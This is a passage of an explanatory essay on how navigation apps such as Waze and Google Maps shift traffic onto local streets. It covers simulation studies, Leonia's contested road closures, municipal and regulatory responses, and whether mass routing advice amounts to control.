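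Whether drivers settle into the bad equilibrium may depend on the information they use. In *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual cars on Braess's network. In their test case with 248 cars, the equilibrium trip took about 764 time steps without the new road and between 895 and 978 with it. In earlier simulations that they describe, drivers who relied on their memory of past trips reached the equilibrium. Drivers who relied on live, app-style information reached it in light traffic, but swung back and forth around it in heavier traffic. In one case where the new road should have shortened trips, drivers who followed live information still ended up slower.

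### When drivers act on a forecast

Those swings happen because any forecast can become wrong when many people act on it. An app estimates how long a street will take, many drivers choose that street, and the added traffic makes it slower than estimated, a result engineers would call overshoot.

An app can report travel times accurately and still send everyone to the slower road. Suppose drivers choose between a street and a motorway in successive waves of 4,000, and the app shows each wave the travel times of the previous one. After a wave in which 200 people used the street, the app shows 19 minutes for the street and 39 for the motorway. If everyone then takes the street, the trip takes 95 minutes. The next wave sees 95 minutes for the street and 20 for the motorway, so everyone takes the motorway, and the trip takes 40. The wave after that goes back to the street.

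If only 300 drivers in each wave react, the number on the street climbs from 200 to 500, then 800, then 1,100, and after that it alternates between 1,100 and 800. Trips on the street then vary between 37 and 31 minutes, a difference few drivers would notice.

Real apps are less crude, because they update often and their users set off at different times. But travel times always respond with some delay, since a driver who has just turned towards a street has not yet slowed it down. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) studied a mathematical model in which drivers can change route at every junction in response to live travel times. They proved that congestion can keep moving back and forth between two parallel highways. They also showed that traffic settles down if drivers react more slowly, which a company could arrange through how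 often its app updates its suggestions. Their model does not let queues spill back through junctions, so it is better evidence that such swings can happen than of how often they do.

Apps could also deliberately spread drivers over several routes by giving them different advice. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes this proposal by Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The companies would have to work together, and according to the article, they probably wouldn't like the idea.

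Toso and colleagues found another way advice can backfire. In their model of two routes, each road can take in only so many cars, and fewer when it is congested. If many drivers use an app and nearly all of them follow its advice, more cars can try to enter the faster route than it can accept. The excess cars queue at the entrance, even though the two routes together have room for everyone.

People may learn to avoid some of this. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026), volunteers chose between routes in a laboratory. When all of them received information about past congestion, they did worse at first. Over time they changed how they responded, and groups in which some or all members had the information did better than groups with none. Commuters could learn the same way on a road they drive every day, but drivers who meet a crash on an unfamiliar motorway get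 only one attempt.

### Simulations of app use in real cities

A two-road example cannot show which of these effects is strongest in a real city. Researchers have mostly relied on simulations, because no city can remove the apps for a month to measure how traffic changes. In a typical study, they simulate a realistic number of trips on a real road map and vary the share of drivers who follow an app.

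The most favourable result comes from another simulation, Google's study of Salt Lake City. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a day's traffic from December 2020 on a map of about 45,000 road segments, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. At first, all the vehicles followed routes taken from the location records of Google users. The researchers then chose some vehicles at random, equal in number to the drivers who had asked Google Maps for directions at that hour, and gave each one the fastest route at the moment of departure. The savings already mentioned, 6.5 percent of travel time and 1.7 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, are averages for these vehicles alone. Among those whose route changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 percent.

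The study gives no figure for other drivers. On the two roads, a study of only the 800 drivers who switched would have shown that each saved four minutes. It would not have measured the effect on the 200 locals who lost their shortcut or on the people in the houses.

The savings are also small in absolute terms. The average trip was about six kilometres, and the researchers excluded trips of more than 20 minutes. On a ten-minute trip, a 6.5 percent saving is 39 seconds. They expected larger savings once traffic recovered from the pandemic, and noted that some vehicles in the first scenario may already have been following an app, which would make the measured benefit too small. But their simulated rush-hour trip times typically differed from real ones by about 25 percent. Some of that error presumably cancels out because both scenarios come from the same model, but it is large compared with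 a 6.5 percent saving.

In *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems*, Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane (2022) simulated a day of traffic across the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips and about a million road links. They raised the share of drivers who could reroute from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten. Total delay fell with each increase, although the improvement was small beyond 70 percent. When everyone could reroute, only about 2 percent of trips changed course, and those trips took 16 minutes less on average.

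Traffic moved off highways and onto local roads, as residents say it does. In the morning rush hour, about 7,000 kilometres of local road received extra cars. Three quarters of that length got fewer than six, too few for anyone to notice, but the rerouting congested 110 kilometres of local road. The region as a whole benefited while a small number of streets bore much of the burden, which a regional average would not show.

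In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Fremont, one of the cities that had restricted turns to keep out cut-through traffic. The simulation covered about 21 square kilometres beside an interstate between 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., with some 130,000 vehicles, nearly half of them passing through. Traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 percent of drivers rerouted during the trip, and worst when none did or when 90 to 100 percent did.

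They also modelled congestion like a disease, in which a jammed road "infects" its neighbours at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ. The ratio β/γ measures how fast jams spread relative to how fast they clear. It was lowest when 40 percent of drivers rerouted, and rose to about 1.34 at 50 percent and 1.45 at 100 percent.

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, with between zero and 100 percent of cars following routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, TomTom and Mapbox. They ran each setting ten times, changing which drivers followed the advice. At full adoption, cars used up to 14 percent fewer stretches of road than when nobody followed an app. Traffic moved towards main roads, and in Florence the share of emissions on motorways and other high-capacity roads rose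 from about 18 to 36 percent.

In light traffic, the apps mostly cut carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they also did so when few drivers used them, but beyond some level of adoption the benefit usually stopped growing or shrank. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers used Google Maps or TomTom, and were about a fifth lower at full adoption. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40 percent of drivers used Google Maps, and heavy use raised them by 2.2 percent compared with no app. For Bing Maps, the increase was 9.1 percent.

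TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed much the same pattern. The route that burns the least fuel for one car can burn more once thousands of cars take it, so routing each driver to save fuel does not solve the problem.

### Why the simulations disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' assumptions about how drivers without an app choose routes. Chan and colleagues assumed they take whichever route would be fastest on empty roads, however bad the jam. Such drivers crowd onto highways, so an app is almost certain to help by moving some of them onto local streets.

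Cornacchia and colleagues used a different method to simulate drivers who navigate poorly without an app. They multiplied the travel time of each stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5 and had each driver take the route that then looked fastest. These drivers spread out over many roads, and the app concentrates them on main roads. The opposite shifts in the Bay Area and Italy may therefore be due more to the routes assumed for drivers without an app than to the apps themselves.

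In the Fremont simulation, drivers without an app were much better informed. Bagabaldo and colleagues assigned them routes from a user equilibrium recalculated every 15 minutes of simulated time. An app helps people less when they already know the best routes, so it is not surprising that its harms showed up sooner. Real commuters are probably somewhere in between. They know their usual road and a few alternatives, but not about a crash that happened five minutes ago.

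The studies also differed in the kind of advice drivers received. In the Bay Area and in Fremont, drivers could change route during the trip in response to simulated jams. In Salt Lake City, they received live advice only at departure. The Italian simulations left out live advice. It might have spread some cars out again once the main roads filled up, but Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that apps and drivers who keep reacting to each other would make the concentration worse. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

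A model's results also depend on the size of the area it covers. A model of one district leaves out the time drivers save outside it. When the model covers a whole region, traffic that ruins one street may barely change the total.

For these reasons, a city could not adopt 30 to 60 percent as a target, and Bagabaldo and colleagues warn against applying their result elsewhere. The studies support a more modest conclusion, that the first users of an app bring most of the benefit to traffic as a whole, while later users add less and sometimes do harm. Chan and colleagues also found that the benefit levelled off, even though they had set up the comparison in the app's favour.

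The simulation matched Bay Area traffic counts best when 60 percent of drivers could reroute, a share that fits surveys of how many Americans with smartphones use maps every day. This is indirect evidence of the real share, because errors elsewhere in the model could produce a good match at the wrong share. If 60 percent is roughly right, the Bay Area already had most of the benefit of rerouting by 2019, the year most of the counts come from.

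### What the simulations leave out

Cornacchia and colleagues say they did not run their test on real roads because a company that tried would see only its own users, and because accidents and roadworks make every day different. Google has since tested a routing change on live traffic in ten cities, but it did not compare traffic with and without apps.

Simulated drivers also follow advice more often than real ones. In the Bay Area model, everyone who received a better route took it at once. Chan and colleagues suggest treating lower compliance as lower adoption, so that 80 percent adoption with half the advice ignored would count as 40 percent. That works if people ignore advice at random, but less well if they reject detours through back streets and accept those along main roads, because the model would then overestimate traffic on the back streets.

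The models mostly leave out the harm to residents. They can show how many cars use a street and how much exhaust those cars produce there, but not how many children cross it or how often an ambulance gets stuck.

When driving gets faster, some people drive who would otherwise have taken a train, travelled at another time or stayed at home. Transport planners call this induced demand. Calculations like this one usually leave it out too, by treating the number of trips as fixed. On the two roads, the app cut the average trip from 38 minutes to 35. If that attracted another 750 drivers, the trip would take 38 minutes again, with 1,150 cars on the town street.

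## What municipalities did and what worked

A town can change some of the inputs to a routing app's calculation, though not the calculation itself. It can restrict who may drive on a street, rebuild the street so that driving through takes longer, or send the company corrections to its map. Legislators can also try to regulate the recommendations directly. Leonia started with a rule for drivers, which was much easier to pass than to defend in court.

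### Rules for drivers

From 22 January 2018, Leonia reserved about 60 streets for residents and people with business in town. The restriction ran from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). Three main roads stayed open to everyone. Residents hung yellow tags in their windscreens. Anyone convicted of breaking the rule faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail.

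The borough passed the rule partly to change the apps' maps. Buffalo Toronto Public Media reports that Mayor Judah Zeigler told NPR he had been talking to Waze and Google Maps for some time, and that they could remove the streets only if the map showed them as restricted. On the second morning, the bridge was backed up for more than an hour. Police chief Thomas Rowe checked Waze on his way to work, and it recommended staying on the motorway. Daily Voice's *Leonia Road Closures* quotes him as saying some usually packed streets were empty.

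Leonia does not seem to have fined anyone. Zeigler said in May that police had issued no citations, and in August the borough's attorney said that the borough had never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*. But in the first two days officers stood at the main shortcuts, turned back cars without a tag and gave out hundreds of warnings, which may also have kept drivers away. Rowe told WNYC that traffic had been falling since the borough announced the rules in December, before officers began turning cars back. This suggests that publicity also helped, or that he overestimated the drop.

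The ban also hurt local shops and restaurants. The borough had put up modified "Do Not Enter" signs at its borders, and business owners complained that these scared away customers who were allowed in. They protested outside borough hall and called for a repeal. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that Zeigler agreed that the signs were a problem and promised new ones, but kept the ban. One restaurant manager doubted that new signs would bring her diners back.

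### How the Leonia case ended

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia every workday, sued the borough eight days after the closures began. She argued that they violated her right to travel on public streets, according to Courthouse News. The borough relied on a 1970s Supreme Court decision that lets local governments restrict commuter parking in residential areas. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a commuter's parked car can keep a resident out of a space all day, while a passing car is using the road for travel, as intended.

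The courts never settled that argument, because Leonia lost on a narrower point. New Jersey law requires the state's transportation commissioner to approve any local traffic rule that affects a state road, including any rule for a street within 500 feet of one. Many of the streets Leonia closed run into Grand Avenue, a state road, and the borough didn't have the commissioner's approval. On 30 August 2018, Judge Peter Bariso declared the ordinances void.

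In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the borough asked the judge to strike out only the closures of streets next to Grand Avenue. Bariso (2018) refused because too few closures would have remained to serve the borough's purpose. He added that no New Jersey statute gives a town the power to create "no through" streets. The residents' complaint did not persuade him, and he wrote that they simply had to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. He believed drivers on the state road would suffer more from the closures than Leonia would without them.

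By then the borough had passed new ordinances, which split the streets into those near a state road and the rest. The commissioner rejected them without examining Leonia's evidence, relying on a 1955 attorney general's opinion. In March 2020 the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court ordered her to review them properly (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, 2020). She did so and rejected them again that October. The same court upheld her decision on 29 April 2022 (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, 2022). No later ruling appears to have revived the closures.

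The commissioner's reasons undercut Leonia's claim that the apps were to blame. Leonia had relied heavily on a traffic report from 1998, eleven years before Waze launched. It had also submitted three years of traffic counts and a statement from the police chief, but not the municipal engineer's certification that the law requires. The commissioner found from the state's own counts that Leonia's rush-hour traffic was not due to drivers leaving the highways and cutting through to the bridge.

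That finding contradicts the borough's whole case, but its weight is hard to judge because the 2022 ruling does not give the dates of the counts. If the state counted cars while the apps still showed the streets as closed, or during the pandemic, the timing alone would explain why it found little cut-through traffic. The judges asked only whether the commissioner had enough evidence for a reasonable decision, the usual test when a court reviews a state agency, and did not check the counts.

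The legal standard also makes approval harder for any town in Leonia's position. The commissioner need not approve a measure unless it appears to serve safety and "the expedition of traffic on the public highways", and she can reject one that puts an undue burden on state highways. A closure meant to keep commuters on the highway will nearly always add to the traffic there, so the town has to justify it on safety grounds. One of Leonia's examples was a woman who died after being struck and dragged on a day of long delays at the bridge, but according to Butler Eagle she was hit by a school bus, which would have been in Leonia anyway.

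### Rules that treat every driver alike

Other places have avoided some of these problems with rules that apply to drivers wherever they live. Fremont's turn restrictions at commuting times, for example, apply to residents too. Such a ban needs no tags and avoids the charge of discrimination against outsiders, but the residents it protects also have to drive around the block.

Some local governments have a standing procedure for such bans. In Maryland, the Montgomery County Department of Transportation's *Leighton Avenue Access Restriction Recommendations* followed the steps in a county regulation. Officials received a request, confirmed that Leighton Avenue was a neighbourhood street that qualified, and carried out a traffic study. The study recommended considering a ban on right turns into the street during weekday rush hours. Leonia, by contrast, had closed the streets first and defended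 the engineering later.

Turn bans also have the best measured result of any response. Side-street traffic fell around Toronto's Allen Road, even if the new station entrances explain part of the drop.

The Austrian state of Tyrol has restricted through traffic on a much larger scale. Since 2019 it has banned through drivers from leaving the motorway at certain exits on busy weekends and holidays, when queues on the way to Italy would otherwise spill into the villages. Police at the exits turn back drivers who have no destination in the area. District authorities issue the bans under Austria's road traffic code. German politicians objected that the bans discriminated against foreign drivers, much as Rosa had objected to Leonia's treatment of outsiders. Because the bans cover many exits along a corridor, they are less likely than Leonia's closures to send the same cars through the next village.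 Enforcing them takes many officers on the busiest days of the year, more than Leonia's force of 18 could provide.

### Changing the street

Kelcie Ralph, who teaches urban planning at Rutgers University, questioned the need for Leonia's ban. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), she recommended traffic diverters, narrower streets and one-way systems instead. She said a town can't keep people off its streets, but it can make the streets "so slow and so much of a pain" that drivers are better off waiting for the bridge. Apps would then stop suggesting the route.

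Her argument fits the way routing software works. A restriction reaches the app only if someone enters it in the map, but a slow street shows up in the speeds that drivers' phones report, so a town that slows its streets does not need the company's help. Slower streets also deter commuters who learned the shortcut years ago. In Olohan's *Street fight moves back to court room*, Rosa, the borough's opponent in court, likewise proposed stop signs, speed bumps and one-way streets. She said that Leonia preferred closures because they did not inconvenience its own residents.

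How much delay a street needs depends on how bad the jam is. In the two-road example, 1,000 cars use the town street once everyone has the app, and both roads take 35 minutes. If the town slows the street by five minutes, the balance becomes

20 + x/200 = 20 + y/50

which puts 3,200 cars on the motorway and 800 on the street. Five minutes is a great deal of delay to get from speed bumps, and it removes only a fifth of the cars. To get back to the 200 cars of the days before the app, the town would have to slow the street by 20 minutes, when an empty street takes only 15 minutes to drive. Slowing a street may defeat a shortcut that saves three minutes, like the zigzags through Leonia that Zeigler described. It will not do much on a day when the motorway is 20 minutes slower.

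A diverter can work even on such a day. It is a barrier placed across a junction so that cars have to turn while cyclists and pedestrians can go straight on. In the software's road map it removes an arrow altogether, and no jam elsewhere can make a missing arrow attractive, although another way round may still exist. Ralph may have been too confident even so. Rowe said that Leonia had tried temporary barriers to no avail, according to Sklar, in *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?*

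These measures also waste time that a charge would not. With the five-minute slowdown, every driver takes 36 minutes instead of 35, so drivers lose 4,000 minutes in total. If each car harms residents as much as ten lost minutes, residents gain the equivalent of only 2,000 minutes. If the town blocks the street completely, all 4,000 drivers take 40 minutes on the motorway, so drivers lose 20,000 minutes and residents gain the equivalent of 10,000. Either measure does more good than harm only if each car harms residents more than 20 lost minutes would.

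The case for blocking a street is strongest where the shortcut leads back into the same queue, as it seems to in Leonia, because sending the cars back to the motorway then delays drivers as a group very little.

Somerville, a dense city next to Boston, is trying Ralph's approach on a large scale. Its rebuilt streets, called Neighborways, run parallel to main streets and use speed humps or narrowed entrances to discourage drivers from cutting through, according to the City of Somerville's *Glen Street and Otis Street Quick-Build Neighborway*. Cyclists can always ride in both directions, even where cars can go only one way. A federal pandemic relief grant paid for the Glen and Otis project. In October 2026 the city was finishing another project on Tufts Street, where it turned a wide, straight road into a winding one with humps and narrow sections, according to Planetizen's *This Boston suburb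 is filling its roads with obstacles — intentionally* (2026). It has also tried small roundabouts, which a city councillor linked to "a real cut-through commuter traffic problem" in CBS News' *Mini-rotaries in Somerville aimed at slowing down drivers*.

Somerville had gone four years without a traffic death, which is impressive for a city of its density. Safety is the programme's main purpose, but this record doesn't show whether fewer commuters cut through. The city would need traffic counts on the Neighborways and the streets next to them to find that out. Newton, another Boston suburb, commissioned such counts when it redesigned Washington Street, a main road beside an interstate. Consultants measured speeds and volumes at dozens of places, including connecting side streets, in the autumn of 2024 and again a year later, according to Streetsblog Mass' *Traffic Analysis Shows Newton Bikeway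 Project Reduced Car Traffic, Speeding and Crashes* (2026). Newton's success doesn't show that Somerville's programme reduced cut-through traffic, because Newton was changing a main road rather than protecting a shortcut street, but Somerville could use the same method.

### Changing the app's map

Sending data is the cheapest response. Local governments exchange traffic information with Waze through a programme called Waze for Cities. Datta writes that Montreal signed a data-sharing deal with Waze in 2016 and that Toronto has shared data since 2017. In July 2026 Esri, whose ArcGIS software many local governments use to keep their maps, extended its own sharing programme so that a town could pass road closures to Google Maps and Waze from the records it already maintains. Mitchell reports in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that more than 100 communities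 were contributing closures.

A closure feed helps apps route drivers around roadworks, but it does less for a town that wants to keep cars off an open street. Going by what the companies told Leonia, they will stop routing drivers down a street if it is legally restricted, but not if the town would merely prefer drivers to avoid it. A quiet street past a school has no closure to report, so the town first has to restrict it by law, which caused trouble for Leonia.

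Even a law may not be enough if it takes a form that the apps don't pick up. Despite sharing data with Waze, Toronto had to extend the rush-hour turn ban on Westover Hill Road to twelve hours a day so that the apps would register it. The broader ban also applies when there is no commuter traffic, so residents can't legally turn left at noon on a Sunday.

Some residents have tried to change the data themselves. One in Takoma Park, Maryland, reported fake accidents to make Waze avoid the neighbourhood, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media. False reports are free to make but have no legal basis, and data from the phones of drivers who still use the street will contradict them by showing that traffic is moving normally. If the reports did work, they would send the cars past someone else's house and make reports of real accidents less reliable.

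Courts can also change which streets the apps treat as open. When Bariso struck down Leonia's closures, he ordered the borough to take down its signs and tell the navigation companies that the streets were open again, as CBS News reported in *Judge Rules Against Leonia, N.J.'s Controversial Street Signs*. The borough was in no hurry to remove the signs while it prepared its next legal step. If the apps reopened the streets while the signs stayed up, traffic counts from before and after the apps changed would have helped separate the apps' effect from the signs', but nobody seems to have published any.

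### Regulating the advice

A town could also sue over the routes an app recommends. A Los angeles city council member urged legal action against Waze on safety grounds. Such a case would be difficult to win because the streets are public and drivers choose whether to follow the app. The city would also have to show how many cars came because of the app, and towns lack that figure. An American court would presumably also have to consider whether a suggested route is protected speech. In the Leonia case, the town was the defendant and Waze was not a party.

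France has gone further than most countries by regulating the advice by statute. A 2021 climate law added Article L1115-8-1 to the transport code, which requires digital travel assistants to tell users about low-emission zones on the route and about restrictions on heavy lorries. They must also suggest routes that do not have the aim or effect of causing massive use of secondary roads not designed for heavy through traffic, unless the managers of those roads had planned for such use.

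The most important word here is "effect". No single recommendation can cause massive use of a village street, so the duty only makes sense if it covers an app's recommendations to all its users together. It also applies whether or not the company intended the result. Residents of shortcut streets have been asking for something close to this, and it restores the road hierarchy that the routing calculation leaves out.

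The provision will be hard to apply, though. It does not say how many cars count as massive use. If three apps each send 100 cars an hour down the same lane, each company can say its own share was harmless. A village would also need the companies' records to prove its case. The article sets no penalty of its own, and no fine under it appears to have been made public. Companies have little reason to fear the provision until a regulator or a court sets a number for "massive".

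The European Union has focused on supplying data. Its Delegated Regulation 2022/670 on real-time traffic information has applied since January 2025. It requires road authorities that hold digital data, such as closures and traffic restrictions, to make them available in standard formats through a national access point. This gives a village with a lorry ban a more reliable way to get the ban into every app's map than emailing each company, but it does not give the village a right to decide which of two open roads an app recommends.

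### Who gained

The people of Leonia probably gained, at least from January to August 2018. Zeigler said that far fewer cars were backing up on the town's streets and that residents could get around more easily. He had political reasons to say so, but the police chief and the businesses that lost customers also said fewer outsiders were coming. But the borough had to pay for tags, two sets of signs and four years of litigation that it lost, and it had to put the chief and a captain on patrol.

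Fort Lee, which lies between Leonia and the bridge, warned that Leonia's closures might push congestion downstream, Sklar writes. Englewood sent a lawyer to object. Bariso found that the closures had clogged the state roads. Weehawken passed similar restrictions. Each closure makes the remaining side streets nearby more attractive to drivers, which gives the next town a reason to close its streets too. If every town did the same, Rosa said, everyone would have to use a highway to get anywhere.

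Sam Schwartz, a former traffic commissioner of New York City, also worried about each town in the county deciding alone whom to let through. Sklar suggests a regional agreement, which could keep some local roads open to diverted traffic when a motorway is blocked and spread the burden among towns. Before acting alone, Leonia had asked for help from the county, the state and the Port Authority, which runs the bridge, but according to Zeigler it got none.

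Routing apps react faster than municipalities. In Toronto, ten months passed between the council's motion on the Allen Road junction and the turn bans around it. When a street is closed, a routing app will recommend the next one within minutes, without an official decision.

The companies have lost very little from legal closures, which remove a street from every app at once and so leave no company's users worse off than a rival's. If Waze alone voluntarily stopped sending drivers down a street, some of its users would arrive later than drivers using Google Maps or Apple Maps and might switch. This may be why the companies did not act on Leonia's complaints but cooperated readily once it had an ordinance. Their cooperation mattered because without it, 18 police officers would have had to watch 60 streets for nine hours a day.

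## When advice counts as control

A town that closes a street can fine drivers who disobey the order, while the company behind a routing app can only make recommendations. Whether those recommendations can amount to control depends on what "control" means, and people often use the word loosely, as they do "effect", "influence" and "power".

### Effect, influence, power and control

A lorry that breaks down on a motorway has an effect on traffic, because the queue behind it would not otherwise exist. Influence is an effect that works through people's decisions, as when someone mentions a quicker way to the office and a few colleagues try it. Power is the capacity to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, whether or not it is ever used. A police officer at a junction has the power to make cars turn left even on a day when she lets everyone drive straight on.

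Control is the ability to reliably bring about a chosen outcome by changing one's own actions, despite the resistance others can offer. A traffic officer can make every car turn left, but if she cannot predict or limit the queue that forms in that street, she has power over the drivers without controlling the queue.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), used a police officer to explain what power is. He compared the officer with a bystander who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do keep right, but they would have done so anyway, so the bystander has no power over them. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

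M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A doesn't act. Suppose a driver takes a side street with a probability of 0.6 if the app recommends it and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then M is 0.5, and recommending the street to 1,000 such drivers adds about 500 cars to it.

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and his measure, M, ignores intent. That did little harm when he was ranking American senators by their influence over votes. With routing apps it would hide the important difference between intended and unintended effects, because M can be large even if nobody at the company chose the result. Dahl also treated power as a relation among people, including groups and institutions, so in his sense Google can have power over drivers but its software cannot.

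Dahl also wanted a full description of power to include its base, means and scope. A routing company's base is its traffic data and its users' trust, and its means are its recommendations. Its scope is narrow, since the app affects people's routes but seldom their destinations. The police officer changes what nearly everyone does at one junction, while the company changes what a smaller share of drivers do across a whole country. Dahl saw no valid way to combine such differences into a single scale, so the question of which has more power may have no answer.

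### What drivers want and notice

Some critics of Dahl pointed out that the powerful can keep some questions from coming up for a decision. The social theorist Steven Lukes later objected that power also works by shaping what people want or notice. People may then do what suits the powerful without open conflict, and neither side has to be aware of it.

Dahl's formula can cover this in principle, because someone who changes what B wants also changes what B will probably do. But p₂ is hard to find if the adviser has shaped B's wishes for years, because nobody can observe what B would have wanted otherwise.

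Routing apps seem to affect which options drivers consider. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, report that Waze starts giving directions for one route and leaves drivers to look for others. They also cite a survey in which people named speed as the factor they considered most. When the same people saw a trial navigation screen and had to pick a route home from work, 49 percent chose the one that saved fuel and 18 percent chose the fastest. Drivers who never see a fuel-saving route cannot choose it, and a company could mistake their choices for a preference for speed.

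There is less reason to think that the apps created the wish to save time, since drivers were already working out shortcuts from paper maps. Lukes's objection is more convincing when applied to what drivers notice. The screen shows that a side street saves four minutes, but not that it has a school.

### An argument that mass advice is control

The case for calling mass advice a form of control has five premises:

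1. Many people follow the adviser's recommendations.
2. Most of them do so without checking.
3. If the recommendations changed, the combined result would change in a predictable way.
4. The adviser has discretion, meaning that it could give different advice without losing its users.
5. The people affected cannot easily resist.

Therefore the adviser controls the combined result, though it controls no individual.

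People often control a total without controlling any of its parts. A casino cannot decide who wins at roulette, but it can choose roughly how much it takes from the tables in a year by changing what a winning number pays.

Most of the premises correspond to parts of the definition of control. Discretion lets the adviser choose an outcome, and predictability lets it reach that outcome reliably. The role of checking is less obvious, since a driver who compares every route and accepts the app's suggestion adds the same car to the street as one who follows it blindly. But drivers who check would notice if the advice got worse, so the company has more discretion when drivers check less.

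### How often drivers follow the advice

Drivers can ignore routing advice, and they often do. *The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) examined about 26,000 route requests that drivers in the Seoul area made to the navigation service Tmap on two days in December 2009. Compliance was 68 percent in the weekday rush hours, 73 percent at other times on the weekday and 69 percent at the weekend. Drivers complied more on trips under ten kilometres than on longer ones.

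American drivers have reported similar behaviour. Georgia Tech researchers surveyed 237 people, and the University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021) summarises the answers. Of those who used an app, 46 percent said they took the suggested route on 80 to 99 percent of trips, and another 25 percent said they always did.

Compliance is lower when the advice is partly for other people's benefit. In 2015 nearly 20,000 people around Amsterdam used an experimental app that spread its users over several routes and could add up to three minutes to their travel time. In *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*, Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues (2017) could judge compliance on 15,577 trips. Drivers followed the advice exactly on about a fifth of these trips, and on about half if we include trips with small departures that did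 not change the main choices of road.

Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, compared what drivers said with what they did. More than 93 percent of the people they surveyed in Helsinki and Amsterdam said they would take a slower route to keep traffic out of certain neighbourhoods or away from schools, or to cut emissions. An app then offered some of them slower routes on real trips to protect neighbourhoods or schools, and they accepted 47 percent of the time in Helsinki and 62 percent in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam figure comes from only eight drivers and 29 trips. All the participants volunteered for the study, so ordinary drivers might well accept less often.

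But none of these rates measures power in Dahl's sense. He warned about the "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. On a simple comparison of votes, the chameleon looks like the most powerful member of the Senate, though he has no influence on it. Similarly, when an app recommends a commuter's usual road, the record shows full compliance, but M is zero.

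An app that recommends the route a driver would have taken anyway can record perfect compliance without changing anything. This could happen on a large share of trips. Researchers who used GPS to follow hundreds of drivers in four European cities found that about half of the drivers' favourite routes were the ones navigation devices would suggest, according to The Conversation's *Recalculating! By not driving the optimal route, you're causing traffic jams*. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models this mathematically, with an adviser that learns about compliance only from recommendations that differ from the driver's default route.

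The Amsterdam questionnaire came closer to Dahl's question. Among frequent users, 41 percent said the app usually led them to take a different route from the one they had planned. The figure is self-reported and comes from keen users, but it suggests a substantial M. In the Georgia Tech survey, people mostly used apps for first-time or infrequent trips. An app's power over a driver is probably greatest on those trips, because the driver has no habitual route.

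Drivers also reject some kinds of advice more than others. Samson and Sumi recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. They started out on the recommended route on 37 trips, and left the recommended route 153 times in all. Some left it to park, while others avoided roads that were narrow, badly lit or full of pedestrians. One driver turned down a shortcut because he thought it was suitable only for locals. If drivers elsewhere behave like this, a company has less power to send them through back streets than its average compliance rate implies.

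### Whether drivers check

The claim that most drivers follow the advice without checking has the weakest support. Many drivers in Samson and Sumi's study checked the arrival time first, then whether they knew the roads, and compared the recommended route with their usual one. Two drivers said they always followed the app, though one sometimes checked the first few roads. In completely new places, most of the drivers followed it without deviating.

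A better version of the premise is that drivers can't check the advice independently. A commuter who compares the recommended route with her usual one gets both travel times from the same app. Out of the window, she can see the traffic only on the road she is on.

Experience doesn't correct this very well either. When drivers in Samson and Sumi's study left the recommended route, their trips took on average three minutes longer than the app had estimated for the recommended one, yet none of them thought they had lost time. The three-minute figure is uncertain, because individual trips varied a great deal and the app's estimates may have been wrong. Still, drivers who can't tell when their own choice of route has added three minutes would plausibly also fail to notice if the app's choice did.

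### Whether the result is predictable

A routing company can predict roughly how many drivers will follow a recommendation without knowing what any one driver will do. If 1,000 drivers each have a 60 percent chance of following a recommendation into a side street, and they decide independently, between 570 and 630 will turn about 95 percent of the time. The range is wider if something affects many of them at once, such as heavy rain or a rumour about a police check, but a company that watches traffic live can see that happening and adjust.

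A company can also allow for refusals in advance. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) simulated an adviser that learns how often drivers comply and plans around it to bring traffic close to the system optimum. Average travel time came within 2 percent of the result with perfect compliance. An adviser that wrongly assumed everyone would comply did only 0.2 percent worse than the one that learned, so partial refusal hardly mattered in this network. It could matter more in a larger network or among more varied drivers.

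In the 2026 model of an adviser that learns, drivers who refuse advice always take the route that would be quickest on empty roads, so the adviser never faces arbitrary deviations. Real drivers' choices are less regular, as the 153 deviations show, so the model probably understates how hard it is to plan for refusals.

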